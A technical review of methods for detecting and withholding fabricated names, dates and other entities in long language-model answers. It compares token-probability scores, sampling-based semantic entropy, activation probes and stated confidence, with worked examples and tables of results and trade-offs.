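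Counting words is also different from counting false statements. A wrong date such as "November 21, 1942" counts as several words, while a wrong profession counts as one. Conversely, a fabricated unit can contain ordinary words along with a name, and withholding the name might be enough to remove the falsehood. The 11.7% figure for prepositions probably comes mostly from such units. The share of false statements that a system could fix by withholding names may therefore be higher or lower than four in ten.

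One example in the labelling instructions is a biography that introduces its subject as "an American actress and singer" and gives a date and place of birth. The fact-check supported "actress" but not "American", "singer", the date or the place. A perfect name-based system would withhold three of these four unsupported details and leave "singer". Common nouns like this one account for about as much of the fabrication as proper nouns do.

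The estimate comes from one 2023 model and one kind of text, biographies. Biographies are dense with names and dates, so names probably account for less of the fabrication in, for example, an explanation of how a disease develops, and for more of it in a list of references.

### Labelling entities with a web search

A detector of fabricated entities needs many labelled examples, and checking long texts by hand is slow, so Obeso and colleagues automated the checking. They took 2,280 prompts from LongFact, an existing set of questions that call for long factual answers, and wrote about ten times as many new ones, including requests for biographies, legal cases and texts with references. Open models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B, then answered a large sample of these prompts. The prompts asked for as many specific details as possible, so the answers contained unusually many names and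 dates.

Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic with access to web search, then went through each answer. For every entity, it

1. copied out the shortest span that contained the name, date, quantity or citation;
2. searched the web for evidence;
3. labelled the span as supported, not supported, or impossible to settle with the available information.

The labelling model occasionally returned spans that were not in the answer, so a program discarded any span that did not match the answer word for word. The instructions required an entity to be correct in its context, so a real person in the wrong role counted as an error.

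For training and testing, the researchers labeled the unsettled entities as fabricated. A true fact about an obscure person can therefore be labeled fabricated if the web search finds nothing. This may be acceptable for a cautious system, which has reason to withhold unverifiable details, but a detector trained on these labels partly learns to flag details because they are obscure.

A human annotator checked the labels on 50 randomly chosen spans and agreed with 84% of them. Because the sample was small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. The check also did not cover errors that the model never copied out.

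In a second test, the researchers had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and insert 904 errors into 100 of them, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations. The labelling process found 729 of the errors, or 80.6%. The other 175 were all in spans it had not picked out to label. It also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up, so the labels may be less accurate on ordinary model output.

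Even with a 15.8% false-alarm rate, many "fabricated" labels can be wrong, because correct entities usually outnumber fabricated ones. If 20 of 100 entities were fabricated, the process would flag 16 of them and about 13 of the 80 correct ones, so more than two-fifths of the "fabricated" labels would be wrong. If half the entities were fabricated, that share would be about 16%. This much label noise also limits how accurately anyone can measure a detector. Detector scores on 224 answers were nearly the same with labels from Claude Opus 4, a stronger model, but two models from the same developer may make the same mistakes.

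### When the labelled span is too wide

Obeso and colleagues also use the word "entity" broadly. In the answers they analysed, half of the labelled spans were no longer than 5 tokens, and nine in ten were no longer than 13. Dates, people and organisations were the most common types. But the longest spans were whole phrases, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson". The labelling model tended to label a phrase like this when it could not attribute the error to a single name.

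Human annotators also mark spans wider than the error. *ENOKI* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark of labelled summaries. A news article reported that ambush attacks were the leading cause of felonious deaths among police officers, and criticised Waze, a navigation app that shows where officers are. The generated summary called Waze the leading cause of those deaths. The benchmark marks the whole 118-character sentence as fabricated, although only the word "Waze" is wrong. Withholding only that word would remove the error and keep what the article reported about the deaths, which would be lost if the whole sentence were withheld.

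In another example, a model's output traced the earliest collages to the "5th century BC, in the form of wall paintings in Pompeii". The reference text dated the first paper collages to 10th-century Japan. Three annotators marked "5th century BC", one marked only the "5", and three marked "wall paintings in Pompeii". The benchmark merged these marks into one long span, so a system trained on it would learn to withhold the connecting words as well.

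Careful annotators disagree even under controlled conditions. Rykov and colleagues had two people mark the same 100 long answers, and the two agreed on about 80% of the characters. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers call moderate.

Wide labels distort evaluation as well as training. Under a metric that requires exact boundaries, flagging only "Waze" would count as a miss. Rykov and colleagues therefore count a flagged span as correct if it lies entirely inside a labelled one. This is fairer to precise systems but too lenient in other cases, since flagging only the word "is" in the Waze sentence would also count as correct. A better test for span-level abstention would be whether the text is still false after the system withholds the span.

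### Which errors disappear with the name

Withholding a name makes a statement vaguer. For example, "She was born in Kansas" becomes "she was born in some place". The vaguer statement is true if at least one name could replace "Kansas" and make the original sentence true. This gives a simple way to predict which errors a name-based system can remove.

The table applies it to five errors, assuming that the system detects each one perfectly but can withhold only named entities.

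| Error | False statement | Withheld | Is the falsehood gone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person | Earhart took her first flying lessons from Clara Whitcombe. | "Clara Whitcombe" | Yes |
| Another person's prize | Rosalind Franklin won the 1962 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine. | The prize, or "Rosalind Franklin" | Depends on which name the system withholds |
| Wrong last digits | She was born in 2002. | "2002" | Yes |
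| False relation | The Senate rejected the treaty because of opposition from Henry Jackson. | "Henry Jackson" | Not if the reason itself is false |
| False negation | She never married. | Nothing | No |

Earhart did take lessons from somebody (Neta Snook), so removing the invented name makes the first sentence true. Removing the name would not fix a sentence that introduced Whitcombe as Earhart's co-pilot on the solo flight of 1932, because it would still say that she had a co-pilot. Similarly, if a system withholds the author and year from an invented citation, the reader still believes that there was a study.

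In the second sentence, the person and the prize are both real, so a check that looked up each name separately would pass them. But Francis Crick, James Watson and Maurice Wilkins shared that prize, four years after Franklin's death. Withholding "Rosalind Franklin" leaves a true statement, since somebody did win it. In a biography of Franklin, however, the reader knows who the sentence is about, so the system has to withhold the prize instead. The remaining text still states that she won something, which may or may not be true.

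When a year may be wrong, the system has to decide how much text to withhold. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the last token, "02", may be wrong. Withholding that token alone would leave "born in 20", which is useless. The system should use the suspicious token to locate the error, then withhold the whole year. Withholding "born in" as well would lose almost no information, because the phrase tells the reader little without the year.

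The fourth sentence is adapted from the long span about Senator Jackson. Suppose the Senate rejected the treaty and Jackson opposed it, but it failed for some other reason. No senator's name would make the sentence true, so withholding "Henry Jackson" just makes the false explanation vaguer. The system would have to withhold everything from "because" onwards, keeping only the true statement that the Senate rejected the treaty. Obeso and colleagues call errors like this relational and regard them as the core limitation of entity detection. Their labelling process catches some of them by marking long phrases, but the boundaries of these phrases are unclear, and correct details can be withheld along with the error.

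Withholding names can still remove some false relations. If a summary swaps the names of the judge and the defendant, a correct name exists for each position, and withholding both names removes the error. Many of the misused names that Akani and colleagues found may be of this kind.

Earhart married George Putnam in 1931, so "She never married" would be false in her biography, but the sentence contains no name to withhold. A system that could also withhold ordinary phrases might drop the whole sentence. It should not drop only the word "never", because that reverses the claim. The reversed claim is true of Earhart, but if the system wrongly flagged a true sentence, the same edit would make it false.

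## Scoring how likely a span is to be fabricated

To withhold doubtful spans, a system needs a score that separates a wrong "1899" from a right "1932". Most such scores measure doubt, so the system withholds spans that score above a threshold. Researchers have computed these scores from token probabilities, repeated samples, the model's internal activations, and the model's stated confidence.

### Token probability and entropy

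The cheapest scores use the probabilities that a model computes anyway while it writes. For token xᵢ, which follows the earlier tokens x₍₁₎ to x₍ᵢ₋₁₎, the likelihood score is

likelihood score = −log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens)

It is zero for a token that was certain and grows as the token becomes less probable. Entropy takes in every token v that the model could have written at that point:

entropy = −Σᵥ p(v | earlier tokens) · log p(v | earlier tokens)

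Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it is highest when all tokens are equally likely.

Both scores confuse two kinds of uncertainty. Suppose a model writes that Amelia Earhart "was born in Kansas in 1899", and suppose it had these options for the place and the year (treating a year as one token for simplicity):

| | Option 1 | Option 2 (written) | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
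| Place | "Atchison" 0.5 | "Kansas" 0.4 | "the" 0.1 |
| Year | "1897" 0.5 | "1899" 0.4 | "1898" 0.1 |

A low probability may mean that the model lacks a fact or that it has several good ways to state a fact it has learned, and likelihood and entropy don't distinguish the two cases. "Kansas" and "1899" get the same likelihood score, 0.92 (with natural logarithms), and the same entropy, 0.94. But all three candidates for the place can lead to a true sentence, because Earhart was born in Atchison, which is in Kansas, and "the" could begin "the American Midwest", while only one of the candidate years can be correct.

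A word's position in a sentence also affects its likelihood score. A sentence can open in many ways, so its first words tend to have low probabilities even when nothing is wrong. Yeh and colleagues found that the score raised fewer false alarms and missed more errors as a sentence went on. Fabrication in their biographies was most common in the last six words of a sentence, where the score was least sensitive.

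A name or date usually covers several tokens, so their scores have to be combined into one score for the span. Yeh and colleagues average them, while Obeso and colleagues take the highest. If a model writes "18" with probability 0.95 and then "99" with probability 0.40, the tokens' negative log-probabilities are 0.05 and 0.92, so the average is 0.48 and the maximum is 0.92. Averaging can give a span a low score despite a doubtful token if the other tokens are predictable. The maximum avoids this but tends to rise with length, because a long span has more chances to contain an unusual token.

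### Discounting mere differences of wording

Claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to count only the alternatives that would change the meaning. At each position it takes the most likely alternatives to the chosen token, ten of them in the tests by Yeh and colleagues. A second, smaller model then judges whether the text with the alternative entails the text with the chosen token, contradicts it, or does neither. With E for the total probability of the options that entail the chosen token (including the token itself) and C for the total probability of those that contradict it,

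CCP score = −log [E / (E + C)]

In the example, "born in Atchison" entails "born in Kansas", so both options count towards E. The option "the" neither entails nor contradicts "born in Kansas", so it isn't counted. The score for "Kansas" is therefore −log(0.9/0.9) = 0. The other two years contradict "1899", so its score stays at −log(0.4/1.0) = 0.92.

This works only if the smaller model has learned that Atchison is in Kansas. It also compares single tokens, which are often fragments of a name or number and hard to judge for meaning. Like the two simpler scores, it is low whenever the model puts nearly all its probability on a wrong answer.

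### Weighting keywords and passing doubt forward

Focus, a more elaborate score, makes three changes. It scores only keywords, which a standard language-processing program picks out. It reweights each token's probability by how rare the token is in a large collection of documents, so that a name does not look doubtful merely because it is rare. And it passes doubt from earlier tokens to later ones that draw on them. For token i,

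Focus score yᵢ = kᵢ · (hᵢ + 0.9 · dᵢ)

where kᵢ is 1 for a keyword and 0 for any other token. The token's own doubt is hᵢ = −log p̂ᵢ + 2^Hᵢ, in which p̂ᵢ is the reweighted probability and Hᵢ the entropy in bits. The term 2^Hᵢ can be read as the effective number of options. The inherited doubt is

dᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · yⱼ

where j runs over the earlier tokens and aᵢⱼ is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j.

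Without the reweighting, "1899" scores 0.92 + 2.57 = 3.48 if it inherits no doubt. Suppose the text goes on to say that Earhart was 32 when she flew the Atlantic alone. She was 34, but 32 follows from the wrong year, so the model may give it a probability of 0.9, with 0.1 on one other age. The doubt for "32" alone is only 0.11 + 1.38 = 1.49. If 60% of the attention from "32" goes to "1899" and the rest to words that are not keywords, "32" inherits 0.6 × 3.48 = 2.09, and its score rises to 1.49 + 0.9 × 2.09 = 3.37, almost as high as the score for the wrong year.

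However, a correct word that draws on "1899" is treated as equally doubtful. Yeh and colleagues found that Focus missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms towards the end of a sentence than at the beginning.

### How these scores compare on biographies

Yeh and colleagues tested these scores on their HalluEntity biographies. Open models read the finished biographies and supplied the probabilities, so the scores reflect the uncertainty of the model that read the text, which need not match that of the model that wrote it. The earlier version of their paper gives these results for Llama3-8B:

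| Score | AUC | AUPRC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.86 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

Precision is the share of flagged units that are fabricated, and recall is the share of fabricated units that are flagged. Both are measured at the threshold that best balances them. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve. Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.15 because 15% of the units are fabricated.

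Likelihood and entropy are barely better than guessing. At its best threshold, the likelihood score flags about 62% of all units and catches 74% of the fabricated ones. CCP does worse by this measure because its best threshold flags every unit. Its higher AUPRC suggests that its most extreme scores are somewhat more reliable, even though it ranks the whole set no better.

SAR multiplies each token's likelihood score by how much removing the token changes the sentence's meaning, as measured by a separate model. This gives too little weight to names of more than one word. Removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" from a sentence about Santa Cruz barely changes the measured meaning, so both words count as unimportant.

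Focus is clearly the best of the five. If 150 of 1,000 units were fabricated, it would flag about 260 units, including 99 of the fabricated ones. The other 160 or so would be correct, a false-positive rate of 19%. These figures slightly overstate its performance because the researchers chose the threshold using the same biographies.

Much of Focus's lead may come from its keyword filter, which gives a score of zero to words like "is" and "on". These words make up many of HalluEntity's correct units. Based on the word-level rates that Yeh and colleagues report, scoring every noun, proper noun and number 1 and everything else 0 would give an AUC of about 0.64 without using any probabilities. Separating "is" from a birthplace doesn't help a system that withholds names, because it has to separate wrong names from right ones. Focus did this poorly, catching most of the fabricated named entities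 but also flagging many correct ones, such as "American" and the film title *A Bronx Tale*.

Yeh and colleagues tried 17 open models from several families and found that the choice of score mattered more than the choice of model. Using a larger model from the same family usually changed the results by less than 0.01. The exception was Gemma2, where the larger model raised the AUC of Focus by 0.12.

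Rykov and colleagues later tested newer detectors on HalluEntity. Models trained to mark fabricated spans, including their own, reached AUCs of 0.63 to 0.72. Prompting GPT-5.2 to mark the spans gave 0.78, the same as Focus. Their ENOKI system, which extracts individual facts tied to specific words in the text and then verifies each one, scored highest at 0.80. The two studies may differ in set-up, so a gap of 0.02 in AUC means little. The gap in AUPRC is larger: ENOKI scored 0.55, compared with 0.37 for GPT-5.2 and 0.40 for Focus, so ENOKI's strongest flags contain fewer false alarms.

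### Sampling several continuations

Semantic entropy deals with differences of wording by generating several texts and grouping those that mean the same. Obeso and colleagues adapted it to spans in long answers. They cut the answer off just before the span and had the model write ten continuations, each up to twice the span's length. GPT-4.1 then compared the continuations in pairs. Two continuations belong to the same cluster if each entails the other. With p(c) for the share of continuations in cluster c,

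semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) · log p(c)

If six continuations give Earhart's birth year as 1897, three as 1899 and one as 1898, the score is 0.90. If all ten give the same date, some as "July 24, 1897" and some as "24 July 1897", the score is 0, even though the tokens differ.

Grouping by mutual entailment still leaves some harmless variation in the score. "Atchison, Kansas" entails "Kansas" but not the reverse, so five continuations of each would form two clusters and give a score of 0.69 with no factual doubt. Continuations can also vary because a half-finished sentence, unlike a trivia question, may not fix the kind of answer. "She was born in" can lead to a place or a year.

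This may help explain why semantic entropy works better on short answers. With Llama-3.3-70B, its AUC was 0.81 on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but 0.71 on the long answers to LongFact and 0.60 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. Plain token entropy also had an AUC of 0.71 on LongFact.

In this adaptation, the score also doesn't depend on the span the model wrote. If nine of ten continuations contain 1897 and one contains 1899, the score is a low 0.33 even if the model wrote 1899. Comparing the continuations with the written span would fix this, but it wouldn't reduce the computation. An answer with 30 names needs 300 extra continuations, and each name needs 45 pairwise comparisons.

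### Probes on the model's activations

A probe avoids the extra sampling by using the activations that the model computes as it writes. At each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called a hidden state, which later layers use to predict what comes next. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe to predict from the hidden state hᵢ whether token i belongs to a fabricated entity. The basic version is a linear read-out:

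pᵢ = σ(w · hᵢ + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The probe multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1. A sum of −3 gives 0.05, and a sum of 2 gives 0.88. The hidden state comes from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. The probe can score every token as the model writes, with almost no extra computation.

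Training needs a loss, a number that is high when the probe's predictions are bad. The standard choice here is cross-entropy, which is −log p for a fabricated item and −log(1 − p) for a correct one. Applying it to every token causes trouble when the labelled span is wider than the error. Take "born in 2002", labelled as fabricated because the year is wrong, and suppose the probe gives its tokens these scores:

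| Token | "born" | "in" | "20" | "02" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe score | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Token loss | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.61 | 0.11 |

The probe has found the error, yet the token losses add up to 7.7, mostly because it did not also flag "born" and "in". Obeso and colleagues therefore add a span-maximum loss, which looks only at the highest score in the span:

probe loss = (1 − ω) · (sum of weighted token losses) + ω · (sum of span-maximum losses)

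For this span, the span-maximum loss is 0.11. If the label were "correct", the loss would be −log(1 − 0.90) = 2.30, and training would push down the highest score, then the score of any other token that became the highest. The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the token losses give the probe a clear signal at the start, and the span-maximum loss later lets it concentrate on the token that carries the error. Tokens inside labelled spans count ten times as much as other tokens, which would otherwise dominate the loss because there are many more of them.

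A stronger version also changes the language model. It inserts low-rank adapters (LoRA), small sets of trainable weights, into the layers below the read-out, so that the hidden states themselves become more informative about fabrication. But these layers also produce the text, and training them only for detection can alter what the model writes. The researchers therefore add a penalty:

total loss = (1 − λ) · probe loss + λ · penalty

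Most experiments used the ordinary next-token prediction loss as the penalty, with λ = 0.01. The researchers later recommended the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead, which measures how far the changed model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original's. With λ = 0.5, this penalty reduced the divergence on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.0046, and the AUC was still 0.89. GPT-4.1, acting as judge, chose the changed model's answers over the original's 52.8% of the time, so their quality had not suffered.

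### What the probes detect

On long answers, both kinds of probe did much better than the uncertainty scores. These are the results for Llama-3.3-70B, where recall is the share of fabricated entities flagged at a false-positive rate of 10%:

| Score | LongFact AUC | LongFact recall | HealthBench AUC | HealthBench recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
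| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.71 |

(The perplexity of a single token is 1 divided by its probability, so it ranks tokens in the same order as the likelihood score.)

Most of the gain comes from the linear read-out, which leaves the model unchanged. The probes also maintained their performance on HealthBench, whose medical prompts they were not trained on, while the other scores got worse. The LoRA probe still misses more than a quarter of the fabricated entities at this threshold.

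The probes have an advantage over the other scores, which involve no training. They learned from thousands of answers labelled by the same web-search process that labelled the test answers, so they could pick up its patterns, including its errors. A probe can also learn that certain kinds of detail, such as page numbers in citations, are often wrong, whether or not the model was uncertain about the one it wrote.

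Probes transfer well between models, which suggests that they partly check text against what their own model has learned. Obeso and colleagues trained LoRA probes on five models and tested each probe on the other four models' answers. The AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the AUC on a model's own answers. If a probe mainly detected signs of doubt that arise while a model is writing, it should do much worse on text that another model wrote. Probes on larger models worked better on all models' answers, and smaller models' errors were easier to detect. Both patterns fit the same explanation. A developer can therefore check a closed model's output by running it through an open model, though this requires an additional pass.

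Probes trained on short answers transferred poorly to long ones. When the researchers trained linear probes on TriviaQA alone and tested them on LongFact, the AUC stayed about 0.10 below that of probes trained on long answers, however many trivia examples they added. Probes trained on long answers and tested on TriviaQA came within 0.05 of those trained on trivia. The trivia data are unusually clean, because each answer has a single labelled span and the researchers kept only questions that the model got right five times out of five or wrong five times out of five. The data therefore include few borderline cases and no answers with one wrong date among twenty correct details. Keeping only the consistent questions also raises the trivia scores, so the LoRA probe's AUC of 0.98 on TriviaQA for Llama-3.3-70B is a poor guide to how well it would work on a biography.

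The probes had some success even on text with no entities to label. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the highest token score in a solution separated wrong solutions from right ones with an AUC of 0.86 for the linear probe and 0.88 for the LoRA probe.

### Finding and scoring spans together

The probes of Obeso and colleagues score tokens, so a separate program has to decide where each span begins and ends. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a probe that both finds the spans and scores them. It has about 25 million parameters and takes hidden states from three neighbouring layers. It uses 32 learned "queries", a technique borrowed from object detection in images, and each query produces one candidate span. For each candidate, the probe outputs a start, an end, the chance that it is a real span, and an uncertainty between 0 and 1. Spans can overlap, and the probe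 adds less than 3% to the time of the model's forward pass.

SpanUQ's labels come from the model's disagreement with itself. The model answers a question once in the ordinary way and then 20 more times with random sampling. Claude Opus 4.6 splits the first answer into claims, marks the words that express each one, and decides whether each of the 20 samples supports the claim, contradicts it or does not mention it. The label is

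u = contradictions / (supports + contradictions)

If 12 samples support a claim, 4 contradict it and 4 omit it, then u = 4/16 = 0.25. The probe learns to predict u from the first answer alone, which removes the need for sampling later.

Across five open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, SpanUQ's AUC ranged from 0.908 for Mistral-7B to 0.944 for Qwen3-4B, based on a single training run per model. Averages over five runs were slightly lower, from 0.884 to 0.930. Token entropy reached only 0.57 to 0.60 on the same spans. A simpler probe, which received the true span boundaries, reached 0.86 to 0.89.

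SpanUQ also located spans well, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.97. However, it counted a proposed span as matching a labelled one if their overlap was at least 30% of the text the two covered together. This is a loose standard for a system that deletes text, since a match could miss most of a false phrase or include several correct words.

These AUCs cannot be compared with the LoRA probe's 0.90. SpanUQ labels a claim positive when at least as many samples contradict it as support it, without checking any outside source. If a model repeats the same falsehood in all 20 samples, the claim is labeled 0, just as a well-known fact would be. Hidden states might still contain signs of uncertainty about such a claim, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, but training on these labels teaches the probe to score it low.

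They did test the method against outside evidence for one model, Qwen3-14B. Five people who had no part in the project judged 2,000 spans as correct or incorrect, and they had to give an external source for each verdict. They found 18.6% of the spans to be wrong. Errors became steadily more common as u rose:

| Label u | Spans | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
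| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 169 | 87.6% |

The labels thus help distinguish true spans from false ones. But most spans have a low u, so even a small error rate among them produces many errors. The reported rates imply that about 147 of the roughly 372 wrong spans had a label below 0.5. Even a probe that reproduced its labels perfectly would miss about two in five errors at that threshold.

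In the same judgments, withholding the 20% of spans with the highest probe scores reduced the error rate among the rest from 18.6% to 10.5%, while withholding the same share by token entropy reduced it only to 15.2%. These figures imply that the spans SpanUQ withheld contained about 55% of all the errors, and that about half of the withheld spans were correct. Only one person judged each of the 2,000 spans, so the study did not measure how often judges would disagree.

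### Asking the model how sure it is

All the scores so far need either access to the model's internals or many extra samples. A simpler method is to ask the model how confident it is. Goren and colleagues split a text into atomic claims, give the model the full list, and ask for a short explanation and a confidence from 0 to 100 for each claim. A model might give 98 to "Amelia Earhart was an aviator" and 60 to "Amelia Earhart was born in 1899". Subtracting the confidence from 100 gives an uncertainty score.

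They compared this stated confidence with two other ways of scoring a claim. The first was a group of scores computed from token probabilities, of which the best was the average log-probability of the claim's m tokens:

average log-probability = (1/m) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | earlier tokens)

The second, known as P(True), asks the model whether the claim is true and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies:

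P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, the score is 0.75.

On biographies by gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, stated confidence had an AUC of 0.74, average log-probability 0.69 and P(True) 0.35. P(True) did worse than guessing because it tended to score wrong claims higher than right ones. Zhang and colleagues found that P(True) on Qwen3-14B favoured "True" for 93.8% of claims, so it hardly separated them. But PaLM-2 reached an AUC of 0.74 with a similar question about its answers to TruthfulQA, so how well P(True) works seems to depend heavily on the model and the task.

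The probability score may have been at a disadvantage for two reasons. Atomic claims are rewordings, so Goren and colleagues could not use the probabilities from the original text. They instead fed the claims back into the model and measured the probabilities there. Averaging over tokens also dilutes the doubtful part. If a claim has nine tokens, eight of them nearly certain and one with a probability of 0.4, its average log-probability is only about −0.10.

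Obeso and colleagues got much weaker results when they asked two Llama models whether a given sentence from the model's own answer contained a hallucination. The AUC was 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia answers but only 0.58 to 0.68 on long ones. They had left out sentences that mixed correct and fabricated entities, which should have made the task easier. Training the models to answer this question improved the results only slightly.

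Differences in models and methods may explain why stated confidence succeeded in one study and failed in the other. gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model, explained its view of each claim before giving a number from 0 to 100, while the Llama models answered "Yes" or "No" about whole sentences. Goren and colleagues compared stated confidence only with other scores computed from a single finished text, not with probes or repeated sampling, so their result is not evidence against probes. It is quite possible that stated confidence beats token probabilities and that a trained probe beats both. Settling this would require testing a probe and a reasoning model's stated confidence on the same spans with the same labels, which neither study did.

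## How much fabrication entity abstention removes, and what it costs

How well the same detector works depends on how common fabrication is in the text. It removes almost two fabricated names for every correct one it withholds when fabrication is common, but it can withhold seven correct names for every fabricated one it removes when fabrication is rare.

### From detector accuracy to outcomes

Suppose a text contains N entities and a share π of them is fabricated. A detector with recall r and false-positive rate f flags some of them, and the system withholds everything flagged. On average,

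fabricated entities removed = N · π · r

correct entities lost = N · (1 − π) · f

and the risk among the entities that remain is

risk = π(1 − r) / [π(1 − r) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

The best probe that Obeso and colleagues trained for Llama-3.3-70B had a recall of 0.72 at a false-positive rate of 0.10. If 20 of 100 entities are fabricated, withholding the ones this probe flags removes 14.4 fabricated entities and 8 correct ones. Of the 77.6 that remain, 5.6 are fabricated, so the risk falls from 20% to about 7%. The table applies the same two rates to texts with more or less fabrication.

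| Fabricated among 100 entities | Fabricated removed | Correct lost | Risk afterwards | Correct lost per fabricated one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 21.6 | 7.0 | 11.8% | 0.32 |
| 20 | 14.4 | 8.0 | 7.2% | 0.56 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 9.0 | 3.3% | 1.25 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 9.5 | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.8 | 0.6% | 6.8 |

In every row, most entities are correct, so the number of correct entities withheld hardly changes. The number of fabricated entities falls from row to row, so the system withholds more correct entities for each fabricated one it removes. At these rates, it withholds more correct entities than fabricated ones when fewer than about 12% of entities are fabricated.

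If a correct entity earns 1 point and a fabricated one loses w points, withholding a fabricated entity saves w points and withholding a correct one loses 1. The filter therefore improves the total score only if w is greater than the ratio in the last column, the number of correct entities withheld for each fabricated one. At a 20% fabrication rate, the filter helps even if an error is only as bad as a missing detail, but at 2% an error has to be about seven times as bad.

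A weaker detector reaches this point sooner. On the ChatGPT biographies of Yeh and colleagues, where 15% of the units were fabricated, the Focus score would remove about 10 fabricated units and 16 correct ones per 100. The risk would fall from 15% to 7%, at a price of 1.6 correct units per error. (Their units include ordinary words as well as names, so the comparison with the probe is loose.)

As language models fabricate less, a filter with fixed accuracy withholds more correct entities for each fabrication it removes. To keep that ratio at 0.56 when only 2% of entities are fabricated, a detector that still caught 72% of them would need a false-positive rate of 0.8% instead of 10%. A developer can lower the false-positive rate by flagging only the most suspect entities, but this also lowers recall. Detection may also get harder as models improve, since Obeso and colleagues found larger models'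 errors harder to detect.

All these figures cover only entities. In the ChatGPT biographies, named entities contain about 37% of the fabricated words. At that share, catching 72% of the fabrication in named entities would remove only about 27% of the total.

### How often models fabricate

Which row of the table applies depends on the model, the task and the labelling rules. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) collected unusually large counts for Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google. They prompted it for long answers with as many specific details as possible, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro pick out the checkable details and look each one up on the web. Of almost 5 million details, 65.5% were supported and 22.9% were not. The other 11.6% were unsettled because the evidence was insufficient or two separate checks disagreed.

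Prasad and colleagues count only unsupported details as fabricated. Obeso and colleagues also count unsettled ones, which would raise the rate for the same text from 23% to 35%. A published fabrication rate is hard to use without knowing which details it counts.

Fabrication rates are much lower when a model works from a reliable source and a second system checks its output. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), the first drafts contained 284 confirmed fabrications. A verifier then checked the claims, and a rewriter corrected the ones the verifier refuted. Of 1,920 final answers, 32 (1.7%) still contained a genuine error.

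The 1.7% figure is a share of answers, not of details, and comes from one narrow medical task. Neither it nor the Gemma figure applies to the strongest models of late 2026 writing long answers from memory. The 2% row in the table illustrates what happens at a low rate and is not an estimate for any of those models.

Error rates on hard trivia questions are no substitute, because they can differ greatly from rates on easier material. Qwen-2.5-7B answered 14% of TriviaQA questions wrongly in one 2026 study. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that is much harder for language models, Obeso and colleagues found that it was wrong on 94.5% of the questions it attempted. Some benchmarks choose obscure subjects on purpose. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) draws its subjects from a large database of facts, gives priority to the less common types, and asks for three specific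 facts about each subject. This is a sensible way to find the limits of a model's knowledge, but an ordinary answer about a well-known subject contains many easier details.

Measuring a low fabrication rate also requires more accurate labels than most of this research has. The labelling process of Obeso and colleagues has a false-alarm rate of 15.8%, so if only 2 of 100 entities were fabricated, it would mark about 17 as fabricated.

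### Tests that count both gains and losses

There appears to be no published experiment that withholds only named entities from ordinary prose and counts both the fabricated ones removed and the correct ones lost. The counts by Prasad and colleagues come closest. They used two probes on Gemma's internal activations, one to find the checkable details and one to estimate the chance that each was fabricated. They tested the system on prompts for biographies, references, and medical and legal information, and it flagged a detail when the estimated chance was at least 0.7.

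These are the averages per answer for the original model, over three runs:

| | Details per answer |
|---|---|
| All checkable details | 63.6 |
| Fabricated | 17.5 |
| Fabricated and flagged | 10.9 |
| Flagged by mistake | 1.2 |

The researchers asked the model to keep, correct or retract each flagged detail rather than withholding it, but their counts allow a rough estimate of what withholding would have done. It would have removed 62% of the fabricated details and under 3% of the others. This would have kept 81% of all details and cut the share that were fabricated from 28% to 13%. One correct detail would have been lost for every nine fabricated ones removed, far fewer than if Obeso and colleagues' rates were applied to the same text. The loss is low partly because the threshold was cautious and the fabrication rate was high.

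Some of the advantage may come from how Prasad and colleagues counted false alarms. When a flagged detail did not match any known fabrication, they looked it up again and reclassified it as a correct detection if the second search found it unsupported. This could only reduce false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro also labelled both the training and test data, so the probes may have learned some of its mistakes. The "details" included any specific, checkable assertion, not just names and dates.

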